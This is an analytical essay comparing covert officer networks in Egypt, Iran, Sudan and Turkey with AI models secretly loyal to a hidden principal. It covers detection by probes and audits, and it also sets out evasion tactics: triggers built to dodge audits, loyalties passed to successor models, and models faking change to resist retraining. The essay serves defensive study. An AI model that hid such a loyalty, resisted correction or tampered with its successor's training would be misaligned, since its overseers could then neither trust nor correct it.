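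Another approach is to check whether the model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a wide range of falsehoods and tested them on models that lie about a hidden goal. The probes were highly effective, though earlier ones had failed on the same kind of model. But a lie probe only works if the model is lying. A loyal model that has learned only to behave in a certain way in certain conversations may answer "no" to a question about its loyalty without anything inside it that corresponds to a lie.

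*Telling FIBS* also describes the wider evidence as mixed. On many tasks, probes have matched or beaten methods that read only a model's output, but in another 2026 experiment, access to internal activity did not make an AI auditor more successful. Anthropic has built a test-bed called AuditBench that compares auditing tools by having an AI agent audit models with 13 different sets of them.

Only one project found so far applies these methods directly to secret loyalties. *LoyalLens*, a code repository from a short research sprint, claims that a loyal model's internal activity differs visibly from that of a matched clean model, while black-box audits detect almost nothing. Nobody seems to have reviewed it, and its method also requires the clean model for comparison.

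### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 a commercial model behaved somewhat as if it were loyal to one man, Elon Musk. Two days after xAI introduced Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described in a blog post, *Grok*, how he had asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's visible reasoning included the point that Musk's stance could be useful context "given his influence". It searched the social network X for his posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

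Grok did not do this every time. Another user reported that it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it wrote a long comparison of the two sides' arguments.

An obvious suspicion was that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes an AI engineer who said that such oddities had previously come from changes to the system prompt, the instructions a company gives its chatbot. Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained nothing about Musk and told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views because it knew that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he thought the behaviour was probably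 unintended.

On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. xAI presented this as a fault it had investigated and mitigated, and added an instruction that answers should not follow Musk's stated beliefs. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI had also written that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

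xAI's account is believable, since a company that wanted a secretly loyal chatbot would hardly let it print its searches for the owner's opinions. But xAI has an interest in the explanation, and outsiders could not check how training had produced the habit. The Journal noted that xAI had not published a system card, the technical description that usually accompanies a new model. Without evidence of intent the episode does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty. People found it quickly because Grok showed its reasoning and the questions that set it off were ones that many users would ask.

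Models that nobody has tampered with may also favour whoever is in charge of them. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) had models act as a business adviser reporting to a chief executive, and gave them a document showing that the executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target. Cutting investment would help him reach the target but hurt shareholders later. The models' recommendations shifted towards his interests, although nobody had asked them to favour him and they had been instructed to be objective. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a supposedly neutral one therefore needs to know how much favouritism the neutral one already shows.

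### A loyalty that chooses its own moment

No experiment has yet produced a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal. Lamerton and Roger's models could recognise only one situation and respond in only one way. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as an open question whether current methods can build a model that activates in more situations or chooses from more actions. Web searches in October 2026 found no published attempt, though they may have missed one.

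The existing results give some reason to think a broad loyalty would be difficult to train. When Petri's agent played the extremist, in place of the scripted test conversations, Lamerton and Roger's main models showed their loyalty less often, even though the agent knew exactly what to provoke. The three models with diluted training showed it in only 3 of 60 such conversations. The loyalty was apparently tied quite closely to the kind of conversation in which the models had learned it, and a broad loyalty would have to carry over to situations its maker never imagined.

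Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker with better data could close this gap. Their models are also small by current standards. A more capable model would probably understand a principal's interests better from fewer examples, which would make a broad loyalty easier to plant.

Such an experiment would also be harder to score. Lamerton and Roger could define a loyal answer in advance, so they could report that a model had been loyal in 70 per cent of conversations. If the model chose its own methods, the researchers would have to decide whether each slightly slanted report or convenient omission was loyalty, an ordinary mistake or the kind of favouritism untampered models already show.

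## Recruitment, secrecy and activation: officers and models compared

Before the officers in Egypt, Iran, Sudan and Turkey could threaten a government, someone had to recruit them, they had to keep their allegiance secret while they reached useful posts, and something had to prompt them to act. A secretly loyal model would go through a version of each stage. Recruitment is the least similar stage, because one successful act of tampering with a model can replace years of persuasion.

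### One approach at a time, or one training run

A recruiter for a covert network has to tell an officer enough to interest him, and the officer can then report the approach to his commander. Suppose one approach in a hundred leads to a report. A group that wants a hundred members and wins over half the officers it approaches must make two hundred approaches. The chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 per cent.

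Real recruiters lowered the risk by sounding men out first, as they could during the Mansura riot duty and the Sudanese religious courses. A man who refused did not necessarily report the offer. As far as Mohieldin tells us, his friend Usman Fawzi just stayed away from later meetings. But sounding men out is slow, and it limits a network to people its members can observe for a while.

Someone who tampers with a model's training needs to succeed only once, because every copy of the model runs on the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. The copies don't have to be recruited, so there is no offer for any of them to refuse or report.

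An attacker who knows which audits a company uses can also keep adjusting his method until the model passes them, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* explains. The Tudeh's leaders could not test Abbasi this way, and they learned how long he would hold out under torture only after his arrest.

Recruiters mostly looked for men who already half agreed with them, and a model may likewise already have some of what a secret loyalty requires. Kwon originally wrote that a model must learn who its principal is and what he wants. In a comment below *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a reader objected that a large model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party wants and how a secret agent behaves, so one could simply instruct it to treat an unexpected mention of bluebells as a message from its handler. Kwon accepted that the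 model already has this knowledge, but he still thinks it is harder to give a model a lasting disposition to act on it, through training data alone, than to link a trigger to an action. Nasser's fellow officers also resented the British already, but it took him until 1949 to turn that resentment into an organisation.

Using an instruction as a shortcut has drawbacks for the attacker, because anyone with access can read the instruction and it affects only the copies of the model that receive it. Kwon mentions that an attacker could instead alter the constitution, a written set of principles that some companies train their models to follow. He might then not need to poison much data. He would be like a conspirator who rewrites the military academy's syllabus instead of approaching the cadets.

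Unlike Labib's quiet talk with Egyptian officers in Cairo's zoo, tampering with a model leaves records, including logs, training data, the history of changes to the code and differences between versions of the weights. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, auditors identified the model's hidden goal after finding the data that had implanted it. If a company keeps such records, investigators can look for the attacker's one act years later.

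Persuasion might still play some part. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong essay about schemer motivations, suggested that a chief executive could strike a deal with a model that already had hidden aims of its own, and the model would serve him for a time. This is only a suggestion, but such a deal would be much closer to recruiting an officer with a grievance, and it would leave nothing in the training data.

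### Adoption in place of promotion

An officer becomes more dangerous as he rises through the ranks, and a model as institutions adopt it, but adoption is much faster. Levent Türkkan said he sat the entrance examination for a military school in 1989, and by 2016 he was a lieutenant colonel. *AI Integrity* cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

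Neither figure is a good measure of the models' power. A contract might never reach its potential value, and a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot gives it no authority. Some of the models' posts are important, however. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the most advanced models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support the selection of targets.

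Promotion boards judge officers one at a time, so a covert network has to win each post separately. An institution that buys a model can give it hundreds of posts at once. *AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, opens with a fictional scenario set in 2028. After years of attacking American software one system at a time, Chinese intelligence poisons a single coding agent, which then writes security holes into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The company takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code.

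In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discusses how many posts would be enough for a coup, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly have to make everyone expect them to win. This is why they seize radio stations. A minority can succeed if the majority does not know that it is a majority.

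Egypt fits this account well. About a hundred officers took Cairo, and most people first heard of them when Sadat announced their victory. In Turkey the plotters also took the state broadcaster, but Erdoğan appeared on another channel and dispelled the impression that the army had already won.

Davidson suggests that if a tenth of a country's AI systems were secretly loyal, and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the tenth would be enough for a coup. The figure is an illustration, and the argument depends on the other nine tenths staying idle. In Turkey, the majority who were loyal to the government soon acted. What the majority of AI systems would do depends on how their developers designed them. A seemingly prudent rule that AI systems should stand aside in a political crisis would help whoever acted first.

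### Loyal models that build loyal models

Companies replace models faster than officers lose their posts. Kwon expects that a model compromised today will probably not be the one in use when the stakes are highest. An attacker with long-term plans therefore needs the loyalty to pass to the model's successors.

In a scenario from Forethought, a chief executive first replaces his staff with AI systems that openly obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually the company's systems design the robots that an army buys. No other human has to know about the secret loyalty. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project in 2030 and fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty because the project's AI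 is far more advanced than theirs. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots loyal to Reeves surround the White House.

Officer networks reproduced themselves too. In the Gülen movement, graduates supervised younger students, some of whom became officers. But the students could refuse, drift away or later testify against the movement, and some did. A successor model has no such opportunity, because it does not exist until its makers have trained it.

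It is less clear that the loyalty would survive many generations unchanged. New members brought their own opinions into the Free Officers, whereas Forethought assumes that each generation of Reeves's systems transfers the loyalty meticulously. Each transfer would involve a new training process, which might go wrong. If, for example, each transfer had a 90 per cent chance of preserving the loyalty, the chance of it surviving five would be 59 per cent. A principal who could test each generation and repeat failed transfers would have better odds.

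Kwon is somewhat reassured by how a secret loyalty must pass from one model to the next. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by influencing the process that produces its successor, through the training data, weights, design decisions or instructions that shape the new model. Defenders can concentrate on those points. Officers could recruit one another in a private flat, on a posting or at a religious class, so an army had no comparable place to guard, except perhaps the entrance examination.

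Kwon adds that the guards must themselves be trustworthy, and the cases support this. The Iranian police officer who screened recruits to detect Tudeh infiltrators reportedly belonged to the Tudeh network. Similarly, a secretly loyal model might be among the systems that check the next model's training data. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier meant to block harmful requests.

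In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all this would require far more capable AI than existed at the time. Kwon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that models were increasingly automating the development of their successors. Forethought's scenario begins with this automation, but it also requires that few or no humans still supervise the work.

### How many people can talk

A network's secrecy depends partly on how many people could expose it. Let *p* be the chance that any one member exposes the group in a year, whether by informing, talking carelessly or getting caught. If the members' risks are independent, the chance that a group of *N* people stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *N* × *t*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of staying secret for three years is 0.99 to the power 3*N*.

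| People who could expose the secret | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 100 | 5% |

The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the Tudeh officers show how far wrong it can be. Their organisation grew from under a hundred members in 1950 to more than five hundred in 1954. If it grew steadily, that is about 1,200 member-years, and the formula gives about one chance in 170,000 that the secret would last. For the Free Officers, who went from eight members to about a hundred in less than three years, it gives a little under one chance in four.

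The Tudeh officers may have been unusually careful, or leaks may often have done limited damage. The formula assumes that any exposure destroys the group, but a member of a small cell can betray only the people he knows. Cells protected the Tudeh network until the police found booklets identifying its members. Historians also know mostly about networks that lasted long enough to matter, which makes secrecy look easier than it was.

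The risks are also not independent, so a large conspiracy has a better chance of staying secret than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose half of all networks are careful, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent per member, and half are careless, with a risk of 1.9 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but a network of a hundred now has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for three years instead of 5 per cent, because nearly three quarters of the careful networks survive.

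For a secretly loyal model, *N* is the number of humans who know about the loyalty, so running a million copies does not increase it. Three people who planted a loyalty together would have a 91 per cent chance of keeping it secret for three years, and an executive who used AI systems to do the work might be the only person who knew. In Turkey, one major went to the intelligence service on the afternoon of the coup attempt, and his warning disrupted a plan involving thousands of soldiers. If he and his comrades had been copies of one model with the same information, probably either all of them would have gone to the intelligence service or none would have.

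A foreign government would find it harder to involve so few people. It would need people to plan the operation, break into the company and prepare the data, as well as superiors to approve it. An intelligence service is better at keeping secrets than a group of young officers, so each person would probably be less likely to leak in a given year, but the number of people involved would be closer to that of an officer network than to three.

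### Many copies, many chances to be seen

Counting only the humans who know about a secret loyalty leaves out an important risk, which is that the model itself may reveal it. Copies of a model don't decide independently whether to confess, but each copy gives people another chance to notice something odd. Suppose a model holds a million conversations a day, far more than any officer ever had to, and each has a one in a billion chance of revealing the loyalty to someone who recognises it and speaks up. The chance that this never happens over three years is about one in three.

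The discovery would also do more damage to the conspiracy. Catching one officer in a cell might lead to two or three others, but an auditor who showed that one copy was secretly loyal would have shown it for all of them. Auditors can question the same model thousands of times, and it will not remember the earlier sessions or warn the other copies.

How much this helps depends on how broadly the loyalty activates. A model that waits for a password behaves normally in nearly every conversation, so even a billion conversations may reveal nothing. The same is true of a very narrow condition, like the one in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. A model with broad activation is more exposed. Kwon argues that it would have to consider, potentially on every input, whether this was a good moment to help its principal and whether it might get caught. That reasoning could leave traces in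 the model's internal activity even when it decided to do nothing. He admits that methods for finding such traces are still an aspiration.

The most alarming kind of loyalty leaves the most evidence for observers who can see inside the model. Someone who reads only its answers might notice nothing for a long time if the model chose well when to act on that loyalty.

### Orders, dates and triggers

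Officers acted on an order, because events forced a date on them, or on their own initiative. Each has a rough counterpart in models.

| What sets off the action | Among officers | In a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message from the principal | Khartoum, 1989: the party decided and the officers carried it out | A password | The message may leak, or never arrive |
| An event | Cairo, 1952, and Ankara, 2016: plotters feared arrest or a purge | A condition fixed in training | The event may come at a bad time for the principal |
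| The loyalist's own judgement | Tehran, 1953: Lieutenant Shojaiyan helped to stop the first coup attempt | A model that looks for opportunities | The loyalist may act too early, or against the principal's wishes |

A password is the closest match to an order, and somebody has to deliver it. *AI Integrity* suggests that spies employed at Western companies could slip the password into files or code that the poisoned model would read. But each spy is another person who might talk, so activating the model could bring back much of the risk that planting the loyalty avoided. Alternatively, the attacker could make the model respond only when two signs appear together, such as a typically American style of code and the name of a particular company. Laboratory tests would be unlikely to contain both, and nobody would have to deliver a password.

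Whoever sends an order also has to prove who he is. Egyptian officers could recognise Nasser when he came to the door, but in Ankara some soldiers obeyed commands that only looked valid. A loyal model must likewise tell its principal from everyone else. The LessWrong essay lists passwords, facts that only the principal would know and his writing style as possible ways to do this. An impostor, such as an auditor posing as the principal, could imitate any of them.

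The Tudeh officers in Tehran waited for an order that never came. A secret loyalty that a password activates would likewise stay dormant if the principal died, lost his nerve or lost access to the model. It would remain so until the company retired the model, and would be harmless unless someone else discovered the password. Human loyalists can be more resourceful. Rouzbeh, for example, helped keep the Tudeh network going after the party had told it to disband.

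The comparison between a model's activation condition and the date of a coup is looser. The Egyptian committee had chosen 2 August but changed its mind when it heard about the list of names. An attacker fixes a model's condition during training and cannot easily revise it later. If his circumstances change, the model may still do what he once wanted, even when doing so would ruin him.

A model that judges for itself when to act avoids this problem but may misjudge the moment. The officers who mutinied in Khorasan in 1945 expected the Tudeh to follow them, but the party disowned them. The danger grows with the number of copies. If each of a million copies independently had one chance in a million of misjudging the moment, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them acted too early, and one might be enough to expose the rest.

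### Would a model act early?

Officers in both Cairo and Ankara acted when they did because they expected to lose their posts or their freedom. A secretly loyal model might face a similar deadline if its company planned to retrain or replace it, since it could no longer help its principal afterwards.

The model would first have to find out about the plan to replace it. A minister warned Naguib, and friends in military intelligence warned Nasser. A model knows what it learned in training and what it can see while it works, so a customer service chatbot would probably learn nothing about its replacement, but a model that helps write the company's code might see the plans in detail.

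A secretly loyal model that decided for itself when to act would also need a reason to hurry. Officers feared prison or death for themselves, whereas a model that cared only about its principal's interests would weigh the danger to him. It would then have a reason to wait, since acting too soon might expose him. If a password activates the model, the principal is the one under pressure to hurry. A chief executive who expects the police next week may send the password before the plan is ready, much as the Free Officers moved their coup forward by eleven days.

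Banerjee expects a loyal model to behave well for a long time and focus on passing its loyalty on to its successor. Being replaced then matters less, because the successor will continue the work. The Turkish officers could not rely on successors in July 2016, because their younger recruits could not have taken over the brigadiers' posts before the August purge. So a threatened model with access to its successor's training would probably tamper with it quietly rather than attempt anything dramatic. A model without that access would have less to gain from waiting.

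### Banerjee's three conditions

According to Banerjee, a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. The loyalty must take hold as the principal intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have the ability and the position to act on it. The officer networks are a rough test of whether these are the right conditions.

The Tudeh officers met the second condition until 1954 but did not fully meet the third, because they had excellent information but few troops. Banerjee says that a model could meet the third condition by automating AI research, persuading people with superhuman skill or controlling physical machines, and that automated research will come soonest. On this view, the most dangerous Tudeh officer was the policeman who screened recruits, rather than any of the few who may have commanded troops, because he could decide who joined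 the force next.

Iran also suggests that a secret loyalty needs a working means of activation, a condition Banerjee does not list. The Tudeh officers were loyal, hidden and able to do at least something, but they did nothing because the party gave no order. In a model with broad activation, the means of activation is part of the loyalty itself, but a model with a password depends on people who may hesitate or quarrel.

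The secret also has to last longer in some cases than in others. The Free Officers needed to hide only until the morning of 23 July 1952. The Sudanese officers had to hide their party's role for longer, to keep Egypt's goodwill. A loyalty passed from one model to the next would have to stay hidden through every generation until the principal no longer had anything to fear from discovery.

### When the loyalty is not the one the principal wanted

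The principals in these cases had more trouble securing the loyalty they intended than keeping it secret. Nasser and Mohieldin swore obedience to al-Banna and then drifted away from him, and Bashir drove out Turabi, who had put him in power.

The Free Officers are more instructive because nobody in the group had to break a promise. Nothing before the coup had tested whether Nasser and Mohieldin agreed about handing back power, so their disagreement became apparent only after they took it.

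An attacker who plants a loyalty has the same difficulty. He can test a model in situations he can stage, but not in the one he cares about most, in which he has already won. Banerjee's imagined loyalty to Kim Jong Un, for instance, might turn into support for authoritarian governments in general. Banerjee also cites an experiment in which models trained only on insecure code became broadly malicious, even writing that AI should enslave humans.

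Banerjee nevertheless thinks there is little evidence that this will stop attackers, because the loyalties that researchers have planted so far behaved as intended. That is a little too confident, since Lamerton and Roger's comparison model seemed loyal to a type of politician rather than to one man, and neither their experiment nor *Phantom Transfer* tested a model that had gained any power.

The LessWrong essay adds that even a perfectly loyal model would have to decide whether to follow its principal's instructions or his deeper values, and whether to serve him as he was when he planted the loyalty or as he is now. In February 1954, both Nasser and the cavalry officers who wanted Naguib back could claim to be defending what the Free Officers had stood for. A model loyal to a committee or an office might have to choose between two people who both claimed to speak for it.

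An attacker who wrongly believes his AI systems are loyal can lose along with the defenders. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes an attacker who hands power to such systems and then finds that they have other goals. Knowing this might deter some people, but the essay warns that many might accept a 90 per cent chance of losing control to AI in return for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

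### Surviving later training

Banerjee argues that a planted loyalty must also be incorrigible, meaning that the model resists attempts to change it. Suppose training takes a year and the attacker plants the loyalty in the ninth month. Ordinary training in the last three months might remove it, so the attacker has to teach the model to protect the loyalty, for instance by pretending to have changed whenever it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out. The attacker could avoid this by planting the loyalty at the very end, but companies keep training their models after release.

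Officers also went through years of training designed to make them loyal to someone else. If the Turkish government's account is right, boys whom the Gülen movement had recruited at school stayed loyal to it through decades of secular military education, with the help of an elder brother from the movement who kept in touch with them. Such contact can renew a person's loyalty, whereas an attacker may have only one opportunity to instil a loyalty in a model.

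A loyalty might still survive training even if the model does nothing to resist it. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted withstood standard safety training, and one likely reason is that ordinary training seldom includes the trigger. Training changes how a model behaves on the examples it sees, so a loyalty that waits for a rare password or condition could survive because no example elicits it. Banerjee's argument is stronger for a model that looks everywhere for chances to act on its loyalty, since ordinary training would then repeatedly elicit that behavior.

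Incorrigibility would also be a problem for the attacker, because a model that resists correction would resist his corrections too. If he had planted the wrong loyalty, he could not easily fix it. Turabi was in much the same position with Bashir after 1989.

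## Finding and preventing hidden loyalty: what carries over to models

Defenders need to find a planted loyalty only once, but they have to know where to look. The officer networks were discovered mainly because someone talked, papers reached outsiders, or the officers acted. Tests of individual loyalty helped little, and the Turkish government caught many innocent people when it relied on such tests.

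### What gave the officers away

Each way of exposing a network has a rough counterpart for models. The pairing is an inference from the cases.

| What exposed the officers | Example | Counterpart for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informers | A Turkish major went to the intelligence service in July 2016 | An employee who reports a colleague | An attacker who works through AI systems may have no accomplices |
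| Captured records | Mobasheri's booklets identified the Tudeh officers | Training data, logs and differences between versions of the weights | The planted data may look harmless |
| Communications | A captured phone held the Turkish plotters' messages | Logs of what people ask AI systems to do, and the reasoning that models write out | Someone has to find a few messages among millions |
| Interrogation | Abbasi named the Tudeh network's leaders under torture | Questioning the model | The model may not know the answer, or may invent one |
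| Indirect signs | Sudan's new rulers kept Islamic law and promoted Islamists | Tests of the model's behaviour | Ordinary bias can look the same |

Captured records did the most damage to the officer networks, with two booklets exposing hundreds of men. Defenders of AI systems have an advantage over the Iranian police, who depended on Mobasheri choosing to write his list, because a company's computers can log every change to a model automatically. But the Sledgehammer case shows the danger of trusting a file without asking who handled it. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* calls for logs that nobody can alter, and for records of which data went into a model and where it came from.

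Abbasi's confession was useful because the police could check it at the addresses he gave them. Auditors should also check a model's confession, since the model may have invented it. If a model names a condition that triggers its loyalty, the auditor can create that condition and see how the model behaves.

In Sudan, observers interpreted the signs correctly only after the officers had taken power. Auditors can test a model before anyone uses it by staging situations in which a principal would want its help, although they have to guess which situations matter.

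We can't calculate a detection rate from these historical cases, because nobody knows how many networks went unrecorded. Of the four networks in Egypt, Iran, Sudan and Turkey, the authorities broke up one, the Iranian network, before it tried to seize power. That is one in four, but the true rate would be one in ten if six other networks dissolved unnoticed, or seven in ten if security services secretly broke up six others. Researchers who plant loyalties in models know how many there are to find, but their detection rates apply only to the kinds of loyalty they thought to plant.

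### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Screening is difficult when almost everyone is loyal, even with a good test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee's review of the evidence for polygraph screening of staff at US Department of Energy laboratories, gives a worked example. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions.

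The committee imagined screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph that had an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real screening would be less accurate. At any given accuracy, the examiner can still choose how much suspicion it takes to fail someone.

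| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

On the suspicious setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. An employer who dismissed everyone who failed would lose 16 per cent of the loyal staff and still employ two of the ten spies. On the lenient setting, about one in twenty of the people who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. Passing therefore lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent.

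Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in 1994. A single case cannot show how often spies pass, but this one illustrates the National Research Council committee's worry that officials who trust the polygraph may relax their other precautions. The committee also feared that trained spies could control the responses the polygraph measures.

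The same test is much more useful on a group that other evidence has already narrowed down. If the ten spies were among 100 people who had seen a leaked file, eight of them and about 14 innocent colleagues would fail at the suspicious setting, so more than a third of the failures would be spies. The Department of Energy narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the suspicious setting's error rate, that would cut the number of loyal people who fail from over 3,000 to between 320 and 400. But someone who failed would be more likely to be a spy only if spies were more common in the sensitive jobs that remained.

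The committee advised employers who used the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors can follow a doubtful screening test with a more accurate one, but no more accurate test existed for spies. The committee also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. Both conditions would have applied to a devout Turkish officer under interrogation in August 2016.

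### Twenty-five suspects and one model

Auditors of AI systems face a similar problem, with one model and many possible principals. Banerjee counts about 25 principals worth checking first. They are senior officials in hostile states, officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. If auditors test a model for loyalty to each of them, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, then a clean model has a 28 per cent chance (0.95 to the power 25) of passing every test and a 72 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

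Banerjee's longer list adds technical staff with access to the training systems and has 500 to 2,000 names. With the same tests, auditors should expect 25 to 100 false alarms per clean model.

How much an alarm means depends on the base rate. Suppose one model in a hundred is loyal to somebody on the shorter list, and the test for the right principal catches it 80 per cent of the time. After at least one alarm, the chance that the model is loyal rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so the auditors have learned almost nothing.

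Each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent to bring the risk of any false alarm across the whole list down to 5 per cent. If the stricter tests still caught 80 per cent of loyal models, which is optimistic, an alarm would then mean roughly a one in seven chance of a real loyalty. Proving that a test's false-alarm rate is that low would take about 1,500 trials on clean models without a false alarm. The trials would need to cover many different clean models, because repeated runs on one would show only how that model behaves.

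These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which they probably aren't. A model that flatters powerful people in general might set off ten false alarms at once. That pattern would help the auditors distinguish it from a model with a secret loyalty, which should favour one principal over comparable people.

Auditors have some advantages over a polygraph examiner. A model has no career to lose and doesn't become nervous, and repeating a test takes little more than computing time. Repeating it with fresh prompts removes false alarms that arose by chance, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a large amount of ordinary training text that praised one politician. To catch those, auditors need to ask the same questions about similar people, and also ask them of a similar model that nobody has tampered with. Without the second comparison they might accuse a clean model, as *Narrow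 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* showed with its smallest models.

If the favouritism survives both comparisons, the auditors should look for its origin in the training data and logs. A company can reasonably take a model out of service before that search is complete, because a mistake would mostly waste money and time. Accusing a person requires stronger evidence. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model's odd fondness for a famous person may justify a closer look at the model but not at that person. A loyalty that seems designed to escape audits would be much more incriminating. An employee might claim that he had built a loyal model for research and that its transcripts had leaked into the training data, but according to the essay, this excuse would probably fail under scrutiny. Turkish ministries skipped this stage entirely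 when they dismissed people for appearing on a ByLock list.

### Are planted loyalties easier to catch than accidents?

Banerjee argues that defending against secret loyalties is "strictly easier" than defending against misalignment, the harmful goals that a model may acquire in training without anyone intending it. He gives five reasons, and the officer networks support some of them better than others.

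Defenders might be able to use a method for planting loyalties to find them too. If they know the method and have enough computing power, they can plant a loyalty themselves, study the traces it leaves and search other models for the same traces. The attacker will also usually want to check that his loyalty has taken hold, so some way of checking must exist. The Tudeh's booklets similarly let its leaders know who belonged, and the police then used the booklets against them. Banerjee himself calls the argument weak. The attacker's check may be a password that only he knows, and defenders may never learn his method. The classifier that stopped one of the preferences in *Phantom Transfer* needed real examples of the planted data.

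Banerjee also expects attackers to hand the technical work to an automated AI researcher. Someone has to tell that system what to do, in ordinary language and in some detail, so defenders could concentrate on reading what people write to the company's AI systems. The Turkish plotters' messages helped investigators reconstruct the night of the coup attempt. But the soldier at Kayseri got his instructions from a visiting "brother" with a USB drive, so monitoring the base's communications would not have caught them. The LessWrong essay points out that an attacker could prepare his data on outside computers. Someone who poisons public web pages never has to write to the company's systems, and an executive might bypass the monitoring.

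His third reason is that secret loyalties are likely to differ from company to company. An attacker who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals', so a government could give the same work to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and investigate where they disagree. This check may not work for misalignment, because if misalignment is very hard to avoid, every company's models could have it. Having a commander outside the plot similarly helped Erdoğan in 2016, when General Dündar, whose First Army the plotters did not control, noticed that the orders from Ankara broke the usual protocol.

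The cross-check fails if one actor gets into every company, or if one company pulls far ahead of the others. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not. Shared training data is another weakness. *AI Integrity* describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its model R1. Users could exploit the text to get around R1's safety rules. Other companies could collect the same repositories, so one outsider might affect several models at once. Honest models also often disagree, and each disagreement would need an explanation.

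Finding a planted loyalty may lead to the person who planted it. The company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges, which makes the next training run safer. An accidental flaw has no culprit to remove. In Iran, removing disloyal officers worked only when the police had the whole list. The government executed or jailed dozens of left-wing officers after the mutinies of 1945 and 1946, yet the Tudeh network had more than five hundred members by 1954. Some culprits are also out of reach. Gülen lived beyond Turkey's reach until he died, and Banerjee accepts that foreign governments are similarly hard to punish or to expel from a network. An attacker might also plant a crude loyalty to a rival executive for the auditors to find, much as the forgers of the Sledgehammer documents put officers' names on an invented plot.

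The remaining reason is that the list of possible principals is short, while an accidental goal could be almost anything. Kwon makes the same point in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, but adds that checking each name takes a lot of work, because auditors have to test the model in many situations and separate favouritism from noise. The palace in Cairo would have had trouble drawing up the list. Even on the day of the coup, the CIA and the British embassy both guessed the wrong leader. A list of prominent people would miss a little-known engineer, just as it would have missed a little-known lieutenant colonel. Banerjee's longer list might include the engineer, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

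"Strictly easier" is too strong, because an attacker, unlike an accident, can adapt to the auditors' methods. According to the LessWrong essay, the attacker could also alter the weights in ways that ordinary training never would, for instance to hide a backdoor with cryptography or make further training ineffective.

### Posing as the principal

A model that takes secret instructions from one person, its principal, has to recognise that person. The LessWrong essay calls this a weakness for the attacker, because defenders can pretend to be the principal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest test is to write "I am X" above a harmful request, once for each candidate, and look for a name that makes the model much more likely to comply. According to the essay, a competent attacker would probably have trained the model to ignore such an obvious test. Auditors could instead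 try to convince the model that its principal is speaking by building realistic situations, editing its written reasoning as it works, or training it on invented documents.

In Ankara, some soldiers obeyed commands that only appeared to come from the top, so impersonation can work on people. Auditors can try it on a model as often as they like, but counter-intelligence officers usually get one attempt with a suspect, since an officer who becomes suspicious will warn his comrades.

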